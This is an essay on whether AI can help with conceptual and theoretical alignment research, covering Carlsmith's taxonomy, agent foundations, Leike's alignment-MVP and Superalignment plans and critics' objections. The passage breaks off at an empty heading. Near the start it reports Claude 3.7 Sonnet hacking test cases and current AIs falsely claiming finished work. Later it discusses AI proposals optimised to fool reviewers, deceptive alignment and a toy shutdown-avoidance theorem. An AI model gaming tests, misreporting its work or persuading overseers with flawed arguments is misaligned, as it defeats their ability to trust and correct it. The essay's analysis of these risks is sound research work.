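# AI help with conceptual and theoretical alignment research: what was expected and what happened, 2023–2026

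## What conceptual and theoretical alignment research is, and how its results are judged

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Mild failures are already common. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recalled in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often hacked test cases, making programs pass their automatic tests without doing what they were meant to do. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that current systems oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on large tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. People can still catch many of these failures, but nobody has a reliable method for aligning a system whose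 work its developers can no longer assess, the case that worries alignment researchers most.

Since 2022, several plans for making advanced AI safe have relied on AI systems doing much of the alignment research. Whether such a plan can work depends a good deal on the kind of research. Developers can check an improvement in a measurable score the same day, but they may argue for years about an AI's new account of what a goal is.

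### Sorting research by how people check it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three broad kinds according to how people evaluate it.

Researchers in what he calls "number go up" domains judge results mostly by a single clear metric. His example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts internet text. Some alignment research is like this, such as attempts to lower the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks.

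Normal science includes fields like physics and biology. Researchers in these fields ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well run or whether a reading fits the rest of the data, but they still mostly end up agreeing. Carlsmith attributes this record to steady contact with experiments and to formal methods like those used in mathematics. He also counts mathematics and logic as normal science, because people have done decently at judging whether a piece of mathematics is correct, even without software. Most experiments on existing AI models belong in this category. For example, researchers might give a model a hidden objective and test whether various auditing techniques can find it.

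Conceptual research produces results that neither experiments nor formal methods can do much to check. People judge it by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. He rates humanity's record at judging work in these areas as pretty weak, because disagreement in them is wide and lasting. But he grants that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers.

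Carlsmith defines conceptual research by the methods available for evaluating it, not by how deep or abstract the thinking behind it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count as conceptual research under this definition because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

Carlsmith's definition also depends on timing. Work is conceptual if no test is available by the time people need to evaluate it, so an idea can start out conceptual and later become empirical. Early writing about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training for the sake of some other aim, relied on argument alone. As models grew more capable, researchers could test some of its hypotheses in experiments.

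An older usage appears in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021), which calls research "conceptual" if it clarifies confused ideas or looks for approaches, and "applied" if it tests those ideas or adapts existing machine learning to them. Under this definition, a proof about power-seeking is conceptual even if a mathematician could check it quickly. Carlsmith's version is more useful for asking what AI can contribute, because developers can train an AI on a task far more easily when they can tell good output from bad. He uses that distinction himself to argue for automating empirical alignment research first.

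### Agent foundations and its neighbours

Agent foundations is the study of what agency, goals, beliefs and decisions are, using mathematics meant to hold for very capable systems. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Alex Altair writes that he wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, but works by reading mathematics books and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He has never felt that he needed an experiment next. He says that powerful agents do not exist yet, that building one to study would be too dangerous, and that existing models do not display what he is trying to understand. His precedent is Alan Turing, who worked out what computation is before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

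Turing, though, ended up with a definition everyone could use. Altair admits that his own field is "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". Alex and Elizabeth, in *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature* (2024), wonder what it would mean for a field so close to mathematics to have a paradigm. Tristan Trim notes in *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025) that people in the discussion had not settled what the field is.

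One open question in the field is whether a system that reliably steers its surroundings towards some outcome, across many different circumstances, must contain something like a goal, a model of the world and a search over plans. An enormous lookup table that stored the right move for every situation could behave the same way without any of these, so a theorem would have to exclude such tables somehow. The list of *Agent Foundations* posts on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work appears, includes attempts to answer the question from 2022, 2024 and 2025. Most of the work on this question is conceptual research in Carlsmith's division, because the hard part is finding the right notion of "agent-like", and no experiment or proof can show that someone has found it.

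Decision theory asks what a rational agent should choose. The question is mostly academic for people, but a program may be able to read its own source code and prove that it will not take a certain action. The program then has trouble working out what would happen if it did take that action. In ordinary logic anything follows from a false premise, so the program could "prove" that the action leads to disaster, or to paradise. In a comment on adamShimi's post about the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of the field, Rob Bensinger recalled that its researchers ran into problems with self-reference and counterfactuals as soon as they tried to sketch how one might align a very capable AI. He did not expect the eventual solution to look like decision theory, but he claimed that people confused about such basics are badly placed to find good designs, much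 as someone unsure whether chess is computable is badly placed to design a chess program. This too is conceptual research, since a logician can check what follows from a proposed rule for choosing, but whether the rule is the rational one is a matter for argument.

The philosophy of values, as purely conceptual a topic as any in alignment, asks what an AI should be aligned to. What a person says they want, what they choose, and what they would endorse after long reflection often differ. A psychologist can measure the first two and perhaps estimate the third, but the results don't settle which of them should count as the person's values.

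Theoretical alignment research uses definitions, models and proofs. One example Carlsmith lists is a 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues on defending against backdoors. In the paper's setup, an attacker has tampered with a program so that it behaves normally on nearly all inputs but misbehaves on a secret trigger, and a defender has to notice the trigger when it arrives. They prove results about which kinds of program allow a defender with limited computing power to do this.

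### Where theory straddles the division

This last example does not fit neatly into Carlsmith's scheme. He counts mathematics as normal science, yet his list of conceptual alignment research includes the backdoor work, two attempts to formalize agency, and an attempt to formalize reasoning about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Both classifications are reasonable because others have two things to check in a theoretical result. A referee can establish that the theorem follows from the definitions, which is normal science, but has only argument to go on when judging whether the definitions capture anything about real AI systems, which is conceptual research.

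Most of the dispute over agent foundations is about its relevance. The longest reply to Altair's post, from a self-described outsider to AI safety, argued that nearly all elegant mathematics is never applied to anything and that people hear only about the exceptions. The critic added that researchers can test their ideas on humans and current models, and that a theory of agency with no implications for either gives little reason for confidence about future systems. It is also not yet known how far the systems people want to align are agents at all, which the critic thought was perhaps the most important question the field could answer. Another commenter listed ideas that began as pure theory, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, and added that most experiments come to nothing too. The critic replied that those ideas earned their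 standing later, when scientists compared them with observations.

I think the defender is more convincing about where good ideas come from, but the critic is more convincing about how people find out that the ideas are good, which is the question relevant to Carlsmith's definition. Physicists could test relativity with eclipse measurements, but researchers have to decide whether to trust a theory of very powerful agents before any such agents exist to test it on.

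### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and proof assistants

The same contrast appears at the level of single tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria of success on which experts agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as drawing conclusions from a research paper, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output. The two are ends of a spectrum, and a fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. For example, almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though few can state exactly what makes it one. The troublesome tasks are those Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous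 aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence until experiment and a better theory led them to abandon it.

Some work that looks precise also has fuzzy parts. An agent that searches for a model's bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Bowkis and colleagues count these as judgement calls that affect whether the experiment is valid.

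Proof assistants give the most clear-cut check on a result. They are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and Lean is the one people most often use with AI. Somebody first writes the definitions and the claim in Lean's language, which mathematicians call formalization. A person or an AI then writes the proof, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. Lean rejects a proof with even one bad step, however persuasive the English around it. This is useful with language models, which, as Bowkis and colleagues note, can produce mathematical proofs that look compelling and are wrong. It also means that an AI can attempt a theorem many times without a mathematician having to read the failures. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

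Nothing comparable exists for fuzzy tasks, and experts are a noisy substitute. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used the scores to infer which of two proposals each researcher preferred, and estimated that these preferences agreed 53% of the time before discussion. After discussion, estimated agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. In the 92 comparisons where the proposals were at least two points apart on a five-point scale, estimated agreement was 77%, and the best AI model matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because one person had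 misread the text.

All of those proposals were for empirical work, where someone can eventually run the experiment. Specialists probably agree no more readily about proposals in agent foundations. According to adamShimi, they also had less help from peer review in 2021, because machine learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual alignment work. Tests of AI systems, by contrast, favor tasks that are easy to grade. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* points out that such tasks also make good training material, so benchmark scores tend to overstate what models can do on tasks that are harder to grade.

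### The four parts of a theoretical result

"An AI proved a theorem about alignment" can therefore describe very different contributions. We can split the work behind a theoretical result into four parts: posing the question, choosing the definitions, proving the claim, and judging whether it bears on real systems.

In a toy example, a theorist wonders whether AI systems with arbitrary goals would tend to avoid shutdown. She models such a system as an agent choosing among *n* + 1 final states, exactly one of which is "off". The agent's reward for each state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent always picks the state with the highest reward. She defines "tends to avoid shutdown" as picking a state other than "off" more than half the time. An AI then gives her a short proof that the agent does this for every *n* of 2 or more. Because the draws are independent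 and identically distributed, and ties have probability zero under a continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent therefore picks "off" with probability 1/(*n* + 1) and avoids it with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% when there are nine other states.

Lean would accept the argument once somebody had formalized it. It would reject a version that carelessly omitted the word "continuous", because all the rewards might then be equal, in which case no single state would have the highest reward and the proof would fail.

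The proof does not show that the 90% figure applies to any actual AI, because developers do not draw a system's goals at random. Training favours some goals over others, perhaps including a readiness to shut down on request, and a trained network may not maximize any reward at all. Two competent theorists could accept the whole proof and still disagree about whether it is a reason to worry. It would be fair to credit the AI with the proof and the theorist with the question and the definitions, while leaving open whether the result is relevant. If the AI had pointed out that the result depended entirely on the random draw, and had proposed a distribution shaped by training instead, it would also deserve some credit for the definitions.

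That suggests a test for the larger claim. AI-originated conceptual progress would be a question, definition or argument that an AI produced first and that specialists then adopted. Specialists would adopt it by working on the question, proving things about the definition, or giving up a position because of the argument. Praise alone would not count. A proof of somebody else's conjecture, however hard it was to find, would count only if it contained an idea that others went on to use.

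The test has weaknesses. It measures what specialists accept, and specialists can be wrong, as physicists were about the aether. It is also slow, so researchers may not yet have had time to use an idea from the summer of 2026. Credit can also be hard to assign. When a theorist has steered a conversation with a model for several hours, the transcript may be the only evidence of which of them first produced the key definition. Without it, outsiders have to take the theorist's word.

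## What was expected: the hopes of 2022–2023 and the doubts raised against them

Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, suspected that a complete solution to alignment might be too hard for people to find unaided. *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) proposed a smaller goal. Researchers would build an AI system that was aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research, use it to help align a more capable successor, and repeat the process. The name comes from business, where a minimal viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

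### The alignment MVP

Leike thought a shortage of people was holding the field back, since it had more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them. With an alignment MVP, an organisation could get more research done by adding computing power instead of people. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many things at once. It would not need access to the open internet. Its output could leave out some of what it had learned, as long as it was sometimes useful to researchers.

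The plan assumes that people find it easier to evaluate research than to produce it. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike illustrated this with software bugs. Someone reading a large program will miss many subtle bugs, but if a second AI points to a suspicious line, the reader can tell much more easily whether it is a bug.

If the same holds for alignment ideas, an AI can be wrong nearly all the time and still be useful. Leike asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of a million. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good. A batch of 100 then has about a 1% chance of containing a good one, while a batch of a million should contain about 100. But somebody has to pick those out. A reviewer who recognised every good idea in the larger batch and wrongly accepted one bad idea in a thousand would end up with about 100 good ideas and 1,000 bad ones.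 Missing some good ideas matters much less than accepting bad ones, because the AI can produce more.

Leike promised little about conceptual work. He thought writing code was the task most ready for automation, and added that a capable model trained on alignment writing should also help people discuss and generate ideas. But he expected the MVP to lead eventually to a full solution, if one exists, and he did not assume that people would have any fundamentally new ideas about alignment themselves. If the solution needs new concepts, an AI would therefore have to supply many of them.

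He also responded to doubts that people could judge an AI's proposals. He argued that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they will also fail to adopt a good one that a human wrote, so the difficulty would affect all alignment research.

In August 2022, OpenAI published its own approach to alignment research in general, built on the same plan. The company would train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards highly rated ones. It would add recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people with the rating. The aim was a system better at alignment research than people are. OpenAI said it knew of no solution that would keep working however capable AI became. It also conceded that even the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous to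 use without better alignment.

In December 2022, Leike explained why he was optimistic and came closer to promising that AI would help with conceptual work. Most of his reasons were general: the goal was modest, evaluation was easier than generation, and language models looked like a promising route to capable AI. He warned against reading too much into favourable evidence from systems not yet smarter than people. He also addressed a problem he had raised in the MVP post. Day-to-day empirical alignment research looks much like ordinary machine learning, so an AI that speeds up one will probably speed up the other, and developers may reach dangerous systems sooner without knowing any better how to align them. Leike replied that alignment was much less settled than machine learning and still had to "sort out its fundamentals", so tasks that helped researchers find the right concepts and formalisms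 would help alignment more than they helped AI progress in general.

This makes conceptual help more important to the plan than the 2022 texts suggest at first. An AI that only ran experiments would speed up everyone's work, so to help alignment more than other AI research, it would also have to be good at conceptual work, which people find hardest to check.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. Leike described the effort in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people, by mid-2027, and OpenAI committed to it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher first, then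 ask it to work out the rest of the problem.

Leike expected AI to take over one type of task at a time rather than replace whole researchers. He thought the field would automate ordinary machine learning tasks anyway, such as implementing an experiment, running it and looking at the results. His team would concentrate on the rest, including choosing experiments to improve scalable oversight (techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work) and deciding what to do next after finishing a paper. He called the alignment problem "still so vague and confusing" and said experts disagreed a lot about the most promising directions, so help with such decisions would have a large effect. Leike did not use the word "conceptual", but he expected AI to help with conceptual work.

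He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which would multiply the team's output by up to a hundred or a thousand. The multiplier depends almost entirely on how much work people still have to do. If a tenth of their effort goes into conceptual questions that only they can handle, and their time is the limit, automating everything else raises output at most tenfold.

Filan asked how an AI could do this work without becoming a dangerous long-term planner. Leike said researchers could give it small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting new experiments, and piece the results together. Filan objected that even this small task requires a view of the whole problem, because the best next experiment depends on what would most help solve alignment in four years. Leike answered that researchers could put the wider goals in the prompt. During training, a person would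 rate each suggestion by whether it looked better than anything they could have thought of themselves.

That answer avoids a four-year wait to see whether the advice was good, but it relies on a person's impression of a research direction instead of the outcome. If the impression is unreliable, the AI learns to make suggestions that people find impressive, and nobody finds out until much later. The doubters discussed below mostly objected to this step.

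Theoretical work came late in the plan. Leike expected that aligning superintelligence would look quite different from current methods, and he hoped for some formal verification or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, though he did not know what was feasible. He did not expect a roughly human-level AI researcher to start with such work. Its first job would be to align the next version of itself, which could then try a wider range of approaches.

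The team did not last long enough to test any of this. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He then moved to Anthropic. The end of Superalignment shows that a company's commitment to such a programme can be fragile, but it is weak evidence about whether the technical plan would have worked.

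### AI as one contributor among several

In the first long comment under Leike's MVP post, the commenter called weak AI systems that help with alignment a significant part of their own optimism, and thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI was "comparably important" to doing the research oneself. But they also listed ways delegation could fail. AI might become better at causing trouble than at alignment, and so become catastrophically dangerous before it had solved the problem. More realistically, it might be bad at some parts of alignment, in which case people's work would still matter even if AI did most of it. Overseers might struggle to tell what counts as progress. Some work also has to happen in sequence, so a large amount of AI labour late on can't make up for a slow start.

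One consequence is that people who want to automate alignment research should do a lot of it themselves, partly to learn what good work looks like. The commenter still thought researchers should spend a large share of their time on automating it. Another person asked which uses of language models were most promising, and suggested alignment theory, running experiments and general research assistance. The commenter's list of failures suggests that these uses might turn out very differently, since a model can be good at experiments long before anyone can judge its theoretical work.

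Another proposal, cyborgism, left the judging almost entirely to people. Nicholas Kees and a researcher who writes under the name janus put it forward in February 2023. They were wary of handing research to autonomous agents and wanted tools that would let a person steer a language model closely and use its text as raw material for their own thinking. They were especially interested in models trained only to predict text, which produce more varied and surprising continuations than models trained as assistants.

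Cyborgism was the hope from these years most directly about conceptual work, because its proponents wanted to speed up hard thinking itself. It did not promise that AI would contribute anything independently. The person would still choose the question and decide which of the model's continuations to keep, so it would be hard to assign credit for any new idea.

### Whether people can check the outputs that matter

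Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the premise about evaluation. In June 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. One was that a system powerful enough to prevent the disaster would do so with plans that people could not have found themselves. He argued that people could not tell from reading such a plan whether it would turn out well, because its effects would pass through parts of the world they do not understand, and that a plan simple enough for them to check would be too weak to help.

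Yudkowsky later gave an example closer to research. He imagined Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, holding an essay contest to find out what it was getting wrong. In his example, the judges always gave the prize to someone who reassured them that the risk was even smaller than they had thought. He asked how anyone could use those verdicts to train an AI with better views on alignment than the judges had. Training would reward the AI for agreeing with them.

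Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth share this worry, which *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* sums up as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI trained on their judgements may repeat their bad ideas in better prose. Grading the research rather than writing it gives developers an advantage, but it might be small.

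Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), agreed with more of Yudkowsky's list than their public disagreements might suggest. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that people probably could not build a reward function that they would want an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as it could. This includes reward functions based on ratings from human reviewers. So both expected ratings to fail at some level of capability, and the question for an alignment MVP is whether ratings would fail before the system had done enough useful work.

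Commenters debated this at length under Leike's MVP post. One thought Leike had ignored the main problem, which is that selecting proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects any that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. A second AI that learns from the reviewer's decisions is rewarded for finding the reviewer's blind spots.

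An ARC researcher replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. In mathematics, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it, and the same is true in much of physics and computer science, even when nobody has stated a formal theorem. In some other fields, everything depends on complicated judgements. The researcher placed alignment somewhere in between, with large differences between strands of work.

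The objector thought these differences arose because physicists and mathematicians have robust formulations of the concepts they use, which let them check each other's work. Alignment researchers do not yet have such formulations for the things they care about, and the purpose of agent foundations is to find them. On this view, an AI could be trusted to help with alignment only after agent foundations had succeeded, so it would be a poor tool for agent foundations research itself.

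The ARC researcher granted that recognising good work takes effort, but thought that people could recognise a robust formulation much more easily than invent one. Turing's account of computation gives this some support. Agent foundations still has no agreed definitions, but that doesn't show that people would overlook a good one, since perhaps nobody has proposed one yet.

### Persuasive proposals and correct ones

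Another commenter illustrated the worry with made-up numbers. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 binary digits. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ of those are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of the promising ones would actually work. A system that picked a promising proposal at random would find one that works once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, or about once in 10³⁰. Selecting more strictly for proposals that look promising would not improve the odds, because all the candidates already do. Something else in the system would have to favour proposals that work, strongly enough to halve the set of candidates 100 times.

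Closer review would help. According to guesses in a follow-up comment, 2³⁰⁰ proposals would get past the quick ratings used in training, 2²⁵⁰ would get past Christiano after a day's thought, and 2¹⁵⁰ would get past him after five years. By those guesses, five years of review would still leave about a quadrillion persuasive proposals for each correct one.

One commenter pointed out in reply that the counting argument applies equally to proposals written by people. Most possible documents that would convince an expert are wrong, yet human research does not consist almost entirely of persuasive rubbish. The commenter thought it more informative to imagine delegating to people who were competent but did not care about the truth. If the review were short, such people would find it easier to fool the reviewer than to do good work. If the reviewer had plenty of time and well-informed critics to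 point out flaws, doing good work might soon become easier.

The objector answered that a person writing a proposal can see the reasoning that produced it and can often show it to others, while an AI may reason very differently and add a readable explanation afterwards. Someone else noted that human proposals contain honest mistakes, but usually nobody has searched through millions of them for the one most likely to slip past a reader. I think this is the better part of the objection, because we can infer little about what any writer will produce from the number of possible documents, but heavy selection for approval changes which mistakes survive.

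Leike agreed that people would eventually be unable to tell good AI proposals from bad ones that looked good. He distinguished two versions of his premise. In the strong version, people can reject every bad proposal, perhaps along with some good ones, and training on human ratings should then be enough to align the MVP. He thought the strong version unlikely to be true, though possibly true for the first systems that could do useful research. In the weaker version, people with AI assistants are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. Leike was fairly optimistic about this version, because an assistant could point out flaws too hard for a person to find alone.

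The weaker version is more plausible, but it depends on whether a reviewer can check the assistant's criticisms. A reviewer can usually confirm a bug by running the program. But if the assistant says that a definition of "goal" leaves out something important, the reviewer has to judge a second argument, which may be as hard to assess as the definition. Perhaps the exchange would still expose weak arguments, as good seminars do. In 2022, none of the commenters had evidence from alignment theory either way.

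One commenter suggested avoiding the trap altogether by training an AI to imitate existing alignment research, with no reward for approval. Such an AI would have no special incentive to fool its readers, and the commenter thought it could still speed up research substantially. In conceptual work, however, the AI would also copy the confusion in existing research. An AI that wrote like today's theorists, but faster, might produce many more proposals that the field could not choose between.

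### The client who cannot judge the expert

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) moved the argument away from deceptive AI. It begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

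According to Wentworth, people who ask an AI to solve alignment will be in the client's position. They won't know what they need, which questions to ask, or which requests make logical sense. A well-meaning expert might quietly do something sensible instead of what the client asked for, guess wrongly what the client wanted, or deliver something that looks right and hide its problems. Some proposals for automating alignment make the AI a better expert, for example by letting copies of a model discuss a problem. Wentworth thought such proposals would do almost nothing about the client's ignorance, which he expected to be the main bottleneck.

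He illustrated this with a team that asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action the model has just proposed. The model, an early one trained to predict text, produces whatever would probably follow such a question on the internet. The researchers examine it with interpretability tools, find no sign that it is planning to deceive them, and tell their boss, who decides to trust the answer. Nobody lied, but the team came away with a false belief because the model was never trying to answer the question.

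Few people would make exactly this mistake now, and Wentworth expected the real failures to be subtler. But the example shows why he thought preventing deception would not be enough. It also shows why trial and error might fail, since researchers can only fix problems they notice.

Wentworth considered better software interfaces, which can prevent many errors. In one story, pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever looked just like the one for the flaps, and a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem. But the wheel's designer had to know which mistake pilots were making. Wentworth argued that the designer of a weaker AI tool for alignment researchers similarly has to understand alignment, or work closely with someone who does, to know what thinking the tool should support.

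He advised people who hope to hand over the alignment of superhuman AI to become better clients by studying the problem themselves, especially its hardest parts. He did not expect anyone to become a proper expert soon, because there are no superhuman systems to test ideas on, but he thought even partial understanding would help people get more out of an AI. If he is right, experienced theorists should gain from AI earlier than newcomers do, and newcomers should often fail to notice when the help has gone wrong.

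A later reviewer of the post thought Wentworth had been uncharitable, because people can follow many ideas they could never have invented, so even an ignorant client should get some value from an expert. The reviewer added that if people really could not tell good alignment work from bad, somebody who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone, much as Leike had argued. An AI could also learn to explain its answers in the way most useful to its audience. But the reviewer thought it would be hard to test whether such training carries over to alignment research, because the testers don't know the right answers. A reckless company might also ask its AI for advice, get a recklessly confident plan and follow it. Even so, the reviewer thought a very cautious developer might get some use out of outsourcing if it moved one step at a time and spent a long time on each proposal.

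### How general the disagreement is

A year later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth tried to find the root of his disagreement with Christiano. His best guess was that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check and Wentworth does not. His evidence was the things in his own house. He expected that if he researched almost any of them, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would find a flaw that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He had not known to look for the flaw when he bought the item, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. He expected outsourced alignment research to be bad in the same way.

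Several readers thought he had misdescribed the claim. Christiano's side says that checking something is usually easier than making something equally good, which can be true even when checking is hard. Someone who buys a refrigerator with a hidden flaw has still done far better than someone who tries to build one. Wentworth had made a related argument with computer programs. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts, so checking can be harder than producing. The reply was that a client doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs and can reject any that are too obscure to check and ask for another.

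This answer works when the checker can tell that something is obscure. Another reader of Wentworth's post distinguished between outputs that reviewers know they don't understand and outputs they wrongly think they understand. Reviewers can send back the first kind or ask for an explanation, and only the second kind does harm. The reader thought good code reviewers rarely make this mistake. It may be more common with philosophical arguments, where a hidden assumption can feel natural to every reader. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2025 essay pointed out that conceptual mistakes of this sort can also spoil ordinary experiments.

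One commenter argued, against the usual view, that theoretical research might be safer and more useful to delegate to AI than experiments. Mathematical proofs are easier to check than complicated physical products such as air conditioners, so people could ask an AI to supply a proof with each piece of alignment work. Leike and most of OpenAI's plan instead started with code and experiments.

Another comment in the same discussion gives a reason for doubt. Suppose an AI gives you a correct proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for you, according to your long-term values. The proof has to assume things about those values, and you may not understand yourself well enough to tell whether the assumptions are right. The refrigerator could therefore be wrong for you even if the logic is flawless. Alignment theorems about agents or values have the same weakness.

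Wentworth was nearly certain that Christiano was wrong about checking. He still saw a real chance that people would successfully outsource most alignment work to AI, though he didn't expect it to usually work.

### The example of philosophy

The most pessimistic comment on conceptual work came in reply to Leike's argument that people who can't evaluate AI proposals can't evaluate human ones either. Leike had feared that a good proposal would fail to convince people, but the commenter expected bad proposals to convince them too easily. The commenter argued that informal arguments often look good but contain hidden flaws, citing the history of philosophy and of cryptography. Formalizing an argument wouldn't help much, in the commenter's view, because people would still need an informal argument that the formal concepts match what they care about. The commenter also asked how people would know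 when to stop looking for flaws and run the system, even if everyone became properly suspicious.

The two sides then argued over cryptography. A reply said that people clearly recognise a good cipher, or a good attack on one, more easily than they invent either. It added that many famous failures had fairly obvious gaps, which researchers would have investigated if the labour had been cheap, as AI might make it. The pessimist pointed to AES, a standard cipher widely considered secure. Designing it took perhaps only a tenth as much work as the earlier discovery of the kinds of attack a cipher has to resist, and cryptographers still can't prove that it is secure. If they learned how to recognise a secure cipher with certainty, finding one might be trivial by comparison.

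Both sides have a point because they are counting different work. Checking a new cipher against a list of known attacks takes less work than designing the cipher, but building that list took decades of failures. Researchers in agent foundations have few comparable failures to learn from, since the systems their theories describe do not exist yet.

The pessimist thought philosophy was an even better comparison than cryptography, because cryptographers at least have broken ciphers to study. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and decision theorist, had worried about this for years. People seem to make philosophical progress sometimes, but nobody can say how they do it or what makes one philosophical argument better than another. Developers could train an AI to write arguments that philosophers find convincing, but they would not know whether it had learned to reason well or only to persuade them. A confident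 AI with a subtly wrong philosophy might then mislead a whole civilisation.

Dai worries that if an AI learned to do philosophy as well as people do, nobody could confirm that it had. People learned to do philosophy, however imperfectly, without a theory of how it works, and an AI might pick up the same ability from their writing. Later tests of AI philosophy can show whether philosophers like the arguments and whether the AI is consistent, but they can't easily show whether it has that ability.

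### What the later record can test

Only the Superalignment plan had a deadline. Most of the other claims were premises or worries, so the table presents them as predictions and lists the kind of evidence that would strengthen or weaken each one.

| Prediction | Who made the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can pick out good alignment ideas from the many that an AI generates. | Leike, in the MVP post | Specialists adopt an idea that an AI produced first, and it survives later criticism. | Specialists can't agree on which AI ideas are good, or accept ideas that later fall apart. |
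| AI will take over nearly all alignment tasks, including choices about what to study, and help solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. | Leike, interviewed by Filan | Research groups let AI choose their questions and are satisfied with the results. | AI writes the code and runs the experiments, while people still choose nearly all the questions. |
| People will recognise a good formal definition much more easily than they can invent one. | A researcher from ARC, under the MVP post | An AI proposes a definition of agency or goals, and theorists soon agree on its merits. | Theorists remain divided over AI-proposed definitions after careful study. |
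| AI will help experts more than newcomers, who often won't notice when its help has failed. | Wentworth, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* | Experts get sound results, while less experienced users publish work with errors they missed. | Newcomers use AI to produce theory that experts accept and build on. |
| AI will be safer and more useful for theoretical research than for experiments, because it can supply proofs. | A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* | Checked proofs lead to theory that researchers use for real systems. | The proofs are correct, but their assumptions turn out to be irrelevant to real systems. |
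| Convincing but flawed informal arguments will get past reviewers, even when the mathematics is formal. | A commenter under the MVP post | Reviewers accept AI-assisted theory and later find a mistake in what its definitions mean. | Reviewers reliably catch such mistakes before they accept the work. |

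## Evidence from mathematics: what AI systems proved, and who posed the questions

The hopes of 2022 were most likely to be met in mathematics, because proofs are much easier to check than most research. By October 2026, AI systems appeared to have settled hundreds of open mathematical questions, some of them decades old. People had posed nearly all of those questions and supplied the definitions needed to state them.

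In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six, enough for an unofficial gold medal, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so this did not show that a model could do research. But the results led mathematicians who had dismissed the models to try them on their own work, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes.

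### How the systems work

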